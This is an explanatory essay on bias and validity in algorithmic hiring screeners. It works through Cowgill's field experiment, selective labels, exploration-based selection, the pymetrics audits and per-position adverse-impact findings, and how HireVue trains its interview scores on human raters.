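*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment at a company hiring software engineers in one location. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, using more than a million features that covered education, employers, listed skills and the words in the résumé. The target was whether the applicant had received an offer. Applicants who never got an interview counted as failures, just like those who interviewed badly, so the target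 mixed recruiters' decisions with interview results.

The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of those flagged, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went to the recruiters as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

The recruiters chose to interview about 50% of the flagged applicants they handled. In the other half, about 80% were interviewed and the rest had withdrawn. The 30-point difference represents people the model favoured but the recruiters would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications. Their pass rate, calculated by dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews, was 37%. With 400 people in each half, for example, that would mean about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers.

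Cowgill reports that these applicants were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the recruiters favoured. He doesn't specify in the draft whether this means percent or percentage points, so the other group's pass rate could be about 32% or about 23%. The extra applicants accepted 87% of their offers, which is 15% above the comparison figure according to one passage and 18% according to another. They were also 12% less likely to show evidence of a competing offer.

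Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted per day. This measure is crude, but the company did not reward people for it, and colleagues reviewed each contribution. It is also better evidence of good work than an interview result, which is another employee's opinion.

According to Cowgill, the model increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges, and people without referrals or work experience, and the productivity gains came from such non-traditional candidates. But the draft gives no selection rates by race or sex, so readers cannot calculate an impact ratio. Its sections on differences between types of candidate and on the role of noise have headings but no text. Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the paper as published, under review or in progress.

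The experiment also tested only part of what a screening tool does. Applicants the model scored highly got interviews, but no one lost an interview because of a low score. The experiment therefore can't show how many good engineers the model would have missed among the other 39,000 or so applicants.

Cowgill found that the weight the model gave a trait often had the opposite sign from the model's effect on applicants with that trait. A tool can take points off for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters were penalising them more heavily. Similarly, the penalty for the word "women's" doesn't establish whether women would have done worse under Amazon's tool than under its recruiters, and Dastin reports no comparison of the two.

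### How inconsistent recruiters can correct a model

Cowgill theorises that inconsistency in past hiring decisions can help a model unlearn the bias in them. A company can't find out how a certain kind of applicant would have done if its recruiter always rejects them. It gets some record when the recruiter occasionally lets a few through for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Noise in past decisions can help a model correct a prejudice only when the model's target includes something that happened after the decision. At St George's the target was the decision itself, so noise could not have helped.

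In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview, one from a group the recruiter favours and one from a group the recruiter is biased against. Suppose the disfavoured applicants would pass an interview 60% of the time and the favoured ones 30%. If the recruiter picks the disfavoured applicant in 400 of 1,000 choices, those interviews lead to 240 offers and the other 600 lead to 180.

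If applicants who weren't interviewed count as failures, the success rate in the data is 24% for the disfavoured group and 18% for the favoured group. The model therefore always picks the disfavoured applicant, and the pass rate rises from 42% to 60%.

If the recruiter picks the disfavoured applicant only 200 times, the data contain 120 successes for that group and 240 for the other, or 12% against 24%. The model then picks the favoured applicant every time. The pass rate falls from 36% to 30% because the recruiter's occasional picks of disfavoured applicants had been raising it.

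The model corrects the bias when:

q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

Here q is how often the recruiter picks the disfavoured applicant, p₁ is that group's true pass rate, and p₀ is the favoured group's. The condition holds when q exceeds p₀ / (p₀ + p₁), which is one third in this example. If the favoured applicants passed only 10% of the time, q would only have to exceed one seventh, so large mistakes are easier to correct than small ones.

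Cowgill assumes that the disfavoured group is the better one. If the two groups are equally good, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of one half. A model trained on the decisions of a recruiter who picks the disfavoured group 45% of the time would then never pick it. This is a severe limitation, because employers would particularly want a tool to fix mild prejudice between equally capable groups.

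Even when the correction works, it is incomplete. In the first example the data show 24% against 18%, when the true rates are 60% and 30%. Cowgill shows that the bias disappears entirely only if the recruiters chose at random. Prejudiced interviewers can prevent any correction. If they wrongly fail half of the disfavoured applicants who deserve to pass, that group's apparent pass rate drops to 30%, and the group will not look better than the favoured one however inconsistent the recruiters are.

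### Applicants who leave no record

Much of the problem in these examples comes from counting applicants who weren't interviewed as failures. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, argues that developers should treat these applicants' outcomes as missing. In the second example, a model that used only the interviewed applicants would calculate pass rates of 60% (120 of 200) and 30% (240 of 800). These are the true rates, so the model would choose correctly.

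Leaving out the rejected applicants causes its own problems, which researchers call "selective labels". Suppose a firm interviews 480 of 8,000 applicants from group A and hires 48 of them. It interviews 40 of 2,000 from group B and hires four. Counting everyone who wasn't hired as a failure makes group A appear three times as successful, at 0.6% against 0.2%. Among the people interviewed, the hiring rate is 10% in both groups. But group B's figure is based on only four hires, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%, compared with about 8% to 13% for group A.

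The 40 people interviewed from group B may also be unrepresentative. If the recruiters held that group to a higher standard, its interviewees are probably stronger than the other 1,960 applicants, and 10% is too high for the group as a whole. A developer can adjust for this using recorded features, but not for anything the recruiters noticed that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome after accounting for recorded features, and that every type of person had some chance of selection. Without those assumptions, its results are partial.

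This problem affects comparisons of how well a tool predicts for different groups, but not comparisons of selection rates, which don't depend on outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that measuring disparities in prediction only among accepted people gives developers a flawed objective. Lending has the same problem because banks never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of lending models for all applicants.

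Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing record by tracking whether applicants find work elsewhere. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment, found that the AI tool predicted applicants' later employment substantially better than human recruiters did. But later employment depends on other employers' judgement, and they may share the first employer's prejudices.

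### A bonus for uncertainty

Another answer is to interview some applicants partly to find out how they do. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants at the résumé stage and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

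They built two models, both trained only on people who had been through an interview. Each predicted whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. The first model selected the applicants with the highest predictions, which is known as exploitation because it relies entirely on what past data already show. The second added exploration, in the form of a bonus for applicants about whom the data held little information:

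Score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

With a single yes-or-no feature, uncertainty is the distance between the applicant's value and the average, divided by the square root of the total squared deviations in the training data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had studied theatre. The uncertainty is about 0.31 for a theatre graduate and 0.003 for anyone else. If the company interviews another 100 theatre graduates, the uncertainty for theatre graduates falls to about 0.09, and their scores then depend much more on how those 100 did. The real model makes this calculation across all features at once, so an applicant with an unusual work history can also get a bonus.

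Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then ran them on the 39,947 applications that followed. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had. About 13% of the applicants in this later pool were Black or Hispanic.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% (observed) |
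| Exploitation only | 4.2% | 32% |
| With the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| With the bonus, without data on race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Exploitation with racial and gender quotas | 19% | about 10% |

The exploitation model cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, even though it did not count rejected people as failures. One likely reason is that these applicants made up under 5% of the company's hires, so the company hired them less often per interview. The data don't show whether that reflects their performance or the interviewers' prejudice. Women made up 41% of the exploitation model's selections and 38% of those made by the model with the bonus, compared with 34% of the recruiters' selections.

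The exploring model would also fail the four-fifths rule. A group's relative selection rate is its share of the selected applicants divided by its share of all applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants combined have an impact ratio of about 0.60 under the recruiters and 0.22 under the exploitation model. Under the exploring model, they have the highest selection rate, and Asian applicants have an impact ratio of about 0.40. The version without demographic data comes closest to passing, with a lowest ratio of about 0.73, for White applicants.

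The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the recruiters had turned down many of the people the models chose. To estimate the rates, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the recruiters usually rejected. If applicants with certain features had a 2% chance of an interview, each one who got an interview counts as 50 applicants.

This is valid only if the recruiters were not responding to signs of quality missing from the data. That is plausible, since they never met the applicants and saw little that the data left out. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones. This suggests that the strict recruiters weren't detecting such signs.

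A second test gives weaker support. Among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, the company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. For the exploitation model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but each is only about as large as its standard error.

This was also a simulation on old records. Each model could learn only from applicants whom it had selected and recruiters had also interviewed, so the exploring model got no feedback on most of the applicants it selected. "Quality" here means that the company's own interviewers approved of someone who then accepted the job. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the hired workers in their comparison. Workers whom the models scored higher had slightly better ratings, while those whom recruiters preferred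 tended to have worse ones. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the ratings are managers' opinions too.

### What an employer should expect

An employer that trains a screener only on its past decisions should expect it to copy its recruiters' preferences. If the employer also has data on how the chosen applicants did, the result depends on how many people from the disfavoured group were chosen, whether they were chosen for reasons unrelated to their quality, and whether they were later judged fairly. Too little is public about Amazon's screener to say which of these conditions failed. Its near-random recommendations suggest that the models had learned little about who was good at the job, but a model that is almost useless overall can still consistently penalise one word.

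Employers can check some of this before they buy or build a screener. Cowgill suggests a noise audit, which an employer could run by giving the same applications to several recruiters and seeing how often they disagree. The audit has to measure disagreement about the group in question, because recruiters may differ widely over college majors but be consistently biased against women. A model trained on their decisions could then correct the first bias and copy the second.

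A close fit to past data is a bad sign under this theory, because consistent recruiters are the easiest to predict. Cowgill (2019) warns in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that experts' decisions may make poor training data for the same reason. A vendor that picks the best-fitting model could choose the one that copies the most prejudice.

Even a tool that corrects some bias may not keep doing so. Once the tool chooses every interviewee by a fixed rule, the company stops collecting evidence about the people it scores poorly, so the next version has less to learn from than the first. An employer can avoid this by reserving some interviews for applicants chosen at random or because little is known about people like them. Li and colleagues searched industry surveys and found no reports of firms using a hiring model that selects some applicants in order to learn more about people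 like them.

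## How pymetrics scored applicants against employees the client picked

The vendor pymetrics, founded in 2013, asked an employer to pick successful employees, had them play a set of short computer games, and recommended applicants who played similarly. This sample was much smaller and more deliberately chosen than the past applications that Amazon's screener and the one Cowgill studied learned from.

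Brookings noted that hiring vendors rarely disclose their methods, and pymetrics is the main exception. It let computer scientists from Northeastern University read its source code in 2020 and later gave a second group of researchers four years of its recommendations. The Northeastern team concluded that the company's checks for adverse impact worked as described. The second group found adverse impact against Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions it could test. Both findings can be right because the company ran its checks on past players of its games, while the later study looked at the people who applied for the jobs.

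### From fifty employees to a recommendation

A pymetrics job analyst began each project by asking the client about the role and how the client judged performance in it. The client then had high performers in that job play the games, usually 50 to 100 people, according to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The twelve core games came from published psychological studies, and nobody could win or lose them. In one, players pop balloons, which supposedly shows how much risk they tolerate. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Each game produced several features, and the code the Northeastern team examined used 64 in total.

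Pymetrics called the chosen employees the in group. For comparison, it drew an out group from its database of more than two million past players and tried to make that group resemble the likely applicants. To clean the data, it then removed anyone who had missed more than two games, pulled extreme values back to a set limit, filled the remaining gaps with the median, and put every feature on the same scale.

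A support vector machine then learned to distinguish the two groups. It treats each player as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and chooses a boundary by balancing a wide gap between the groups against a penalty for each player on the wrong side. In the simplest version, an applicant's position relative to the boundary is a weighted sum of the features, like the résumé scorer's score.

The in group is so small that a model could do well by rejecting everyone if both kinds of error counted equally. The auditors' report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, calls the algorithm a "biased SVM". Such an algorithm normally penalises missing a member of the small group more heavily than wrongly including someone from the large one, and "biased" refers to this unequal weighting, not to prejudice.

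Once the model was in use, applicants played the same games and got a score between 0 and 1. In the version pymetrics used for its published results, the tool recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. Some clients preferred two grades of recommendation, or five tiers. On average, the tool recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so people without a recommendation were unlikely to get any further.

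### Where the employer's preference enters

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that employers influenced the model mainly by choosing the reference employees. The model learned what to count in an applicant's favour entirely from how those 50 or 100 people differed from other players. Clients picked these employees using different measures of performance, and those that used performance reviews brought their managers' opinions into the model.

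The choice of out group adds a less obvious problem. Suppose a bank has always hired careful planners as analysts, so its good and bad analysts alike plan more carefully than most people. Careful planning will separate the bank's reference employees from the out group, and the model will give it a large weight, even though it doesn't distinguish good analysts from bad ones. To learn that difference, the model would need game data from the bank's weaker analysts. The audited code trained only on the in group and the out group, so a high score meant only that an applicant resembled the chosen analysts more than most players did.

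The sample was also small for the number of features. By Dawes's rule of thumb, 100 employees would support only five or six features, but the model that the auditors examined most closely used 44. A support vector machine handles this better than ordinary regression because it keeps the weights small, but it still has only those employees to learn from. The auditors found that the 44-feature model ranked a reference employee above a comparison player 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed a quarter of the reference employees.

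An employer might also pick employees who are all alike. In a book chapter defending hiring technology, Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook acknowledged that a tool modelled on mostly white and male employees is likely to disadvantage other candidates unless its developers inspect it and remove the bias. Trindel and Polli worked at pymetrics, which said it inspected its tools and removed bias before every launch.

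### Searching for features that pass

To check a model, pymetrics used a separate set of past players, called the bias group, that the model had not trained on. It typically contained more than 10,000 people who had volunteered their race and sex, in equal proportions from each group. The software trained a model on one combination of features, scored the bias group with it and compared pass rates. It then tried other combinations, building on the most promising ones at each step, a method called beam search. It looked for the model that best recognised the reference employees while keeping every impact ratio above 0.8, as the four-fifths rule requires. Data scientists could also see which features correlated with race or sex and remove them by hand.

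A model with only two features, planning and appetite for risk, shows how this works. Suppose the reference employees average half a standard deviation above other players on both. Groups A and B are the same size and plan equally well, but group B averages half a standard deviation lower on risk. The developer keeps the weight on planning at 1 and reduces the weight on risk:

| Weight on risk | Impact ratio if the top 50% pass | Impact ratio if the top 30% pass | Chance that a reference employee outscores another player |
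|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 68% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 64% |

At a weight of 0.4, the model passes at both cutoffs and is almost as good at recognising reference employees as it was at the start. This is how vendors could report much smaller disparities with little loss of accuracy. Halving the weight on risk is enough for the model to pass if half of the players make the cutoff, but not if only 30% do. Pymetrics used the stricter cutoff, the 70th percentile, during its search, then checked the final model at both the 50th and the 70th. If no combination passed, the analyst could ask the client to reconsider how it had chosen its reference employees. If that didn't help, pymetrics abandoned the model.

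This procedure removes only preferences that differ by race or sex. In the example, planning keeps its full weight whether or not it matters for the job. A manager who overrates cautious people and picks them as the reference employees can end up with a model that prefers cautious people of every race, and its impact ratios would look excellent.

### What the 2020 audit checked

In March 2020, Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract for an independent audit, which the team carried out that summer. The company paid through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the team delivered its findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, and they did not say in advance what they would test. The lead auditor also agreed not to take a job with a competitor. The contract, budget and final report are on the team's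 web page, *Algorithm Audits*, but the report's section on model training is blacked out at the company's request. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but according to the paper they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors got pymetrics' documentation and source code, along with eight notebooks, the files in which a data scientist builds a model. One notebook was a blank template, six came from recent client projects (pymetrics had picked five of these at random), and the last came with the full data from one project. The auditors had to assume this material was representative, though they also watched an employee build and launch a model.

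They asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the company's seven groups, five by race or ethnicity and two by sex?
- Did any model use demographic data as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying bad employee data?
- Could a careless or malicious data scientist do so?
- Did the way pymetrics cleaned its data make the fairness tests misleading?

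The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the training data contained no demographic information or obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes.

For the third question, the auditors imagined a client that wanted a biased model and might submit only white men as its reference employees, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as 50 people. They created manipulated reference groups, including some with too many white men, and ran them through the software. The search either found a model that met the rule or found none, and the process stopped. The auditors counted both results as failed attacks.

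This is good evidence that a client could not easily use its choice of employees to get a model with a large racial gap in the test group, but it doesn't show that the choice was harmless. When a search that started from white men produced a compliant model, that model still favoured people who played like those men, even though it selected people from each group at roughly similar rates. The test did not check whether the men were good at their jobs.

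On the fourth question, the auditors found that nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from launching a model without the fairness check. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought this gave reasonable protection.

Black players tended to have more missing values than other players, so pymetrics's practice of filling gaps with the median affected them more. The auditors compared seven ways of filling gaps and found that the median was the worst at reproducing values they had deliberately deleted. But the choice barely affected the fairness results. The audited model met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile, whichever method they used to fill the gaps in the test data. The audit did not give the same assurance for stricter cutoffs, such as selecting only the top tenth of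 applicants.

This work also showed that 30% to 47% of the features measured by the games, depending on the statistical test, had significantly different distributions for men and women. For pairs of racial and ethnic groups, the figure was 18% to 33%. Most of these differences may be small, but they can add up, as the biased manager's proxies did.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, meaning that the software did what its documentation described. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, test combinations of race and sex such as Black women, or audit either the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants or any process it had customised for a client. Most importantly, they did not investigate whether the games measured the traits the company said they did, or whether those traits were related to job performance.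 They considered both questions beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

### Four million applications, job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dating from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto or edit their findings.

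Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of their own in 2023, and had found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. They had combined all applications, regardless of job or employer. When the new team did the same, it got the same result. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The team then tested each position separately:

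| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Suppose, for example, that ten jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants. At nine of them, the tool recommends 55 Black and 58 White applicants, a ratio of 0.95. At the tenth, it recommends 30 Black and 58 White applicants, a ratio of 0.52. Across all ten jobs, it recommends 525 of 1,000 Black applicants and 580 of 1,000 White applicants. The combined ratio is 0.91, so the vendor passes, even though one client's tool recommends Black applicants at about half the rate of White applicants.

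Pooling the positions seems to have hidden racial gaps mainly because a minority of positions had large gaps and the rest diluted them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives a different explanation, in which opposite biases can cancel out if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If large opposite biases had been common here, many positions should have shown adverse impact against White applicants, but only four did.

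US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact separately for each job, so a figure pooled across jobs is at best incomplete, although New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to call for one. The company's own procedure was stricter than its published analysis. According to the documentation that Wilson and colleagues quoted in 2020, the company tested for adverse impact separately for each combination of position and location.

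The team flagged a position for adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Running hundreds of tests produces some false alarms, so the team also applied a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions below 5%. Without the correction, it would have flagged 17.6% of positions for adverse impact against Black applicants and 8.5% for adverse impact against Asian applicants.

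A position is flagged only if its gap is statistically significant, so one with few applicants can go unflagged even when the gap is large. This may partly explain why a tenth of positions accounted for a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The 82 flagged positions received about 490 applications from Black applicants on average, while the other tested positions received no more than about 170 each.

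Press accounts have reported a share of applications as a share of applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) refers to over 25% of Black applicants, and Stanford HAI gives 26% of applicants. In the paper, 25.87% is the share of applications, while 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position.

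These figures count everyone exposed to such a model, whether or not they lost a recommendation because of it. If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have been recommended, or about 7% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or just under 4% of all applications from Asian applicants.

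After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole, and one against men. When the team combined race and sex, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to do, 43.84% of Black women's applications had gone to positions with adverse impact against them. The combined test is harder to pass because it compares each group's selection rate with the highest one, which tends to rise as more groups are added.

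### Why a model can pass before launch and fail afterwards

Every standard model was supposed to meet the four-fifths rule before pymetrics launched it. For several reasons, a model could genuinely pass this check and still fail the rule when used on applicants.

The bias group came from earlier applicants to other pymetrics clients, not from people applying for the job. The company matched it to the job by language and platform, and sometimes by region. Suppose a model passes 50% of both Black and White players in the bias group. The job is in finance, and unusually many of its White applicants have backgrounds like those of the reference employees, so 65% of White applicants pass, while Black applicants still pass at 50%. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is then 1.0 in the bias group but 0.77 among the job's applicants, with the same model.

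Wilson and colleagues raised this concern in 2021. They could not fully check whether the bias group, which included only people who had answered an optional survey, was representative. An internal pymetrics study of four clients' applicants gave them some reassurance about the survey. For the rest, they relied on the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The audit did not cover that retesting. The later study doesn't show how often pymetrics replaced a model, so some of the 82 positions may have had models that were later replaced.

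Reusing models across positions would add to the problem, because a model that treats groups similarly among one position's applicants may not do so among another's. The data contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model.

A model can also pass the bias test by chance. With about 2,000 people from each racial group in the bias group, an impact ratio near 0.8 at the 70th percentile has a standard error of about 0.04, so a model whose true ratio is 0.77 could easily score 0.81. The search makes this more likely because it tries many combinations of features on the same people and keeps those that pass, including some that pass by luck. Testing the chosen model on new players would give a more reliable estimate of its true ratio.

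In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, who worked on the study, guesses that the groups' scores differed because behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Bana mentions a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different for someone at the poverty line than for someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the clients' existing workforces were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on the reference employees. Both explanations are plausible, but the study cannot test either.

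### The same applicant at several employers

When many employers use one vendor, a person its models score badly may be rejected repeatedly. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other client. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would produce.

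To see whether applying more widely would help, the team had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 of them. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But under a realistic pattern of applications, people would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

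An accurate tool would also produce some of this, since a person who is weak at one job may be weak at similar ones. The researchers contrast their results with an earlier experiment, in which 83,000 fictional applications to large US companies led to repeated rejection about as often as chance predicts. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment's designers made the fictional applicants equally appealing apart from traits such as race and age. Employers therefore had few lasting differences in quality to agree on, whereas the pymetrics applicants were real people who presumably differed in ability.

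Different companies shared 42 of the models. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score from both. If the model was fitted to the first company's employees, the second company would be screening applicants by how closely they resembled those employees. The study doesn't describe how pymetrics built the shared models, and very few people applied to two companies that shared one.

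### The case for the tool, and the missing evidence

Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the study. The company's best defence is in its employees' earlier work. The 2023 analysis argued that machine-learning models should be compared with traditional employment tests, which psychologists have struggled for decades to build without adverse impact. Trindel and colleagues note that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed the tests in the *Griggs* case, a ratio of 0.10. The average ratio for Black applicants across pymetrics positions was 0.84. An employer that replaced tests like those in *Griggs* with these games would have greatly reduced its disparity, even if its position was among the 82.

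Nobody has shown how the games compare with what these employers would otherwise have done. Stanford HAI says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the paper doesn't measure an increase because it has no data on how human recruiters would have screened the same applicants. It also cannot show whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well. Trindel and colleagues suggest that the company's search through features was a search for the least discriminatory alternative. This is a reasonable description of its purpose, but the search was limited by the quality of the bias group it used.

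About 60% of applicants in the data did not report their race, and more than half of the positions had too little information to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the problem. They probably did undercount the positions and people affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. Many of the jobs were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule doesn't apply. The records end in 2022, so they are weak evidence about what Harver sells now.

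The largest gap in the evidence is on validity, or how well the models predict job performance. The 2020 audit excluded it, and the 2026 study had no independent measure of it or of how good the applicants were. The company gave the auditors a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and the auditors urged it to publish the results. Employers could collect some evidence themselves by following Bana's advice to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare.

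## How HireVue learned interview scores from human raters

Pymetrics's models learned from employees each client had picked. HireVue, a Utah vendor that hosts recorded video interviews, trains its models on scores from its own trained raters, so a client's managers have much less influence on what counts as a good answer. Two or three raters score each answer using a written guide, which should prevent many of the problems of copying one manager but doesn't remove preferences the raters share.

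### From a recording to a score

An applicant typically answers four to six questions on camera and plays two or three short games. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes how the company scores the answers. Rev.ai software first transcribes the speech. A language model then turns the transcript into 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context, so "bank" affects the numbers differently in a sentence about a river than in one about cash. HireVue adapted this model from RoBERTa, a public language model built by Facebook, and has a separate version for each of 19 competencies, such as adaptability and willingness to learn. Finally, a regression combines the 768 numbers into a score. These models use only the applicant's words, not their face, tone of voice or surroundings.

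The regression is trained to predict a human rating. Around 60 raters scored recorded answers on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", using written examples of typical behaviour. In the guide for communication, a novice's message is disorganised and has no clear purpose, while an expert's is well organised and follows a logical sequence.

On answers the models were not trained on, their scores correlated 0.69 on average with the raters' scores. The square of 0.69 is 0.48, so the models account for about half of the variation in the ratings. HireVue's help page *The science behind AI scored* gives the figure as 0.77 and calls it reliability, which it defines as how well a model replicates trained human raters. Neither figure measures how well people do the job, and the 2025 statement reports no correlation with job performance, although it says employers can later compare scores with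 how their hires did.

HireVue has far more data than an employer with 30 staff. The statement gives 99,411 as both the number of ratings and the number of rated answers. Either way, that is about 5,200 per competency. HireVue (2022) had earlier reported more than 125,000 ratings of more than 30,000 answers, or about four ratings per answer. Still, 5,200 observations per competency is less than half of the 11,500 or more that Dawes's rule of thumb requires for 768 features. The company says its type of regression guards against overfitting, presumably by keeping the weights small.

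HireVue's help pages are less clear about the target. On one undated page, HireVue says that the assessment compares applicants with "top performers for the same position", then explains that analysts' ratings were the input for training. On another, HireVue tells recruiters that the model predicts better than human evaluators. Goldberg's models of clinicians showed that this is possible, but confirming it for HireVue's model would require an independent measure, such as later job performance.

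### What averaging several raters removes

HireVue says its scores resemble those of expert interviewers "but without the unconscious biases". Using several raters supports part of this claim. Suppose each rater adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Averaging three raters cuts the noise to 0.6 / √3, or about 0.35 points. One rater's bad mood, or dislike of a particular joke, then has only a third of its effect on the average score.

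Suppose every rater also takes a point off for a certain accent. The average score is still a point too low, whether it comes from three raters or 60. If only half the raters do this, applicants with the accent lose half a point on average, and a model trained on thousands of answers can learn to deduct that half point. The prejudice cancels out only if other raters favour the accent by the same amount.

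Agreement between raters doesn't rule out shared prejudice, and can even result from it. In this example, if half of the applicants have the accent, the ratings of two unprejudiced raters correlate at 0.64. The ratings of two raters who share the prejudice correlate at 0.71, because they also agree on the penalty. The correlation between a prejudiced rater and an unprejudiced one is only 0.57. A vendor that drops raters who disagree with the rest could therefore drop the unprejudiced ones.

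HireVue held regular calibration discussions with its raters, and re-scored or removed answers on which their ratings varied significantly. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, and a discussion might expose a prejudice if someone objects to it. But raters might also learn the same convention from one another. Raters using the communication guide mark people down for failing to follow "accepted communication styles", and those with similar backgrounds may agree too easily on what is accepted.

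The raters apparently watched or listened to the recordings, since HireVue discarded answers with audio problems. A rater could therefore react to an applicant's face or accent, and that reaction would affect the scores the model learned to predict. The model gets only the transcript, so it can reproduce this bias only to the extent that the applicant's wording reveals the trait the rater reacted to. The wording would then act as a proxy, as in the case of a biased manager's penalty.

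### Penalising gaps between groups

HireVue has another method that can work against a prejudice shared by every rater. According to its 2026 readiness guide, HireVue penalises differences between groups while it trains the scoring models. In simplified form, the training program looks for the weights that minimise:

Error in matching the raters + a × size of the weights + b × score gap between groups

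The developer chooses a and b. A larger b produces a smaller gap but a worse match with the raters' scores. If those scores are prejudiced, a worse match may be an improvement. But the program reduces a gap regardless of its cause, so a setting that halves a 0.4-point gap caused by prejudice would also halve an equal gap caused by weaker answers.

Before a model goes live, HireVue tests it against the four-fifths rule and several statistical measures, including Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations). If a model fails, the company adjusts the inputs responsible. HireVue says on a help page that removing such inputs does not affect overall validity, because it has thousands of data points. This is plausible if other inputs carry the same information, but those inputs may then also be proxies for the same group.

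HireVue also argues that small differences in scores are likely to produce highly similar pass rates, but this is less true when the cutoff is strict. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and two groups' averages differ by a Cohen's d of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If a tenth of the higher-scoring group passes, the impact ratio is only 0.69.

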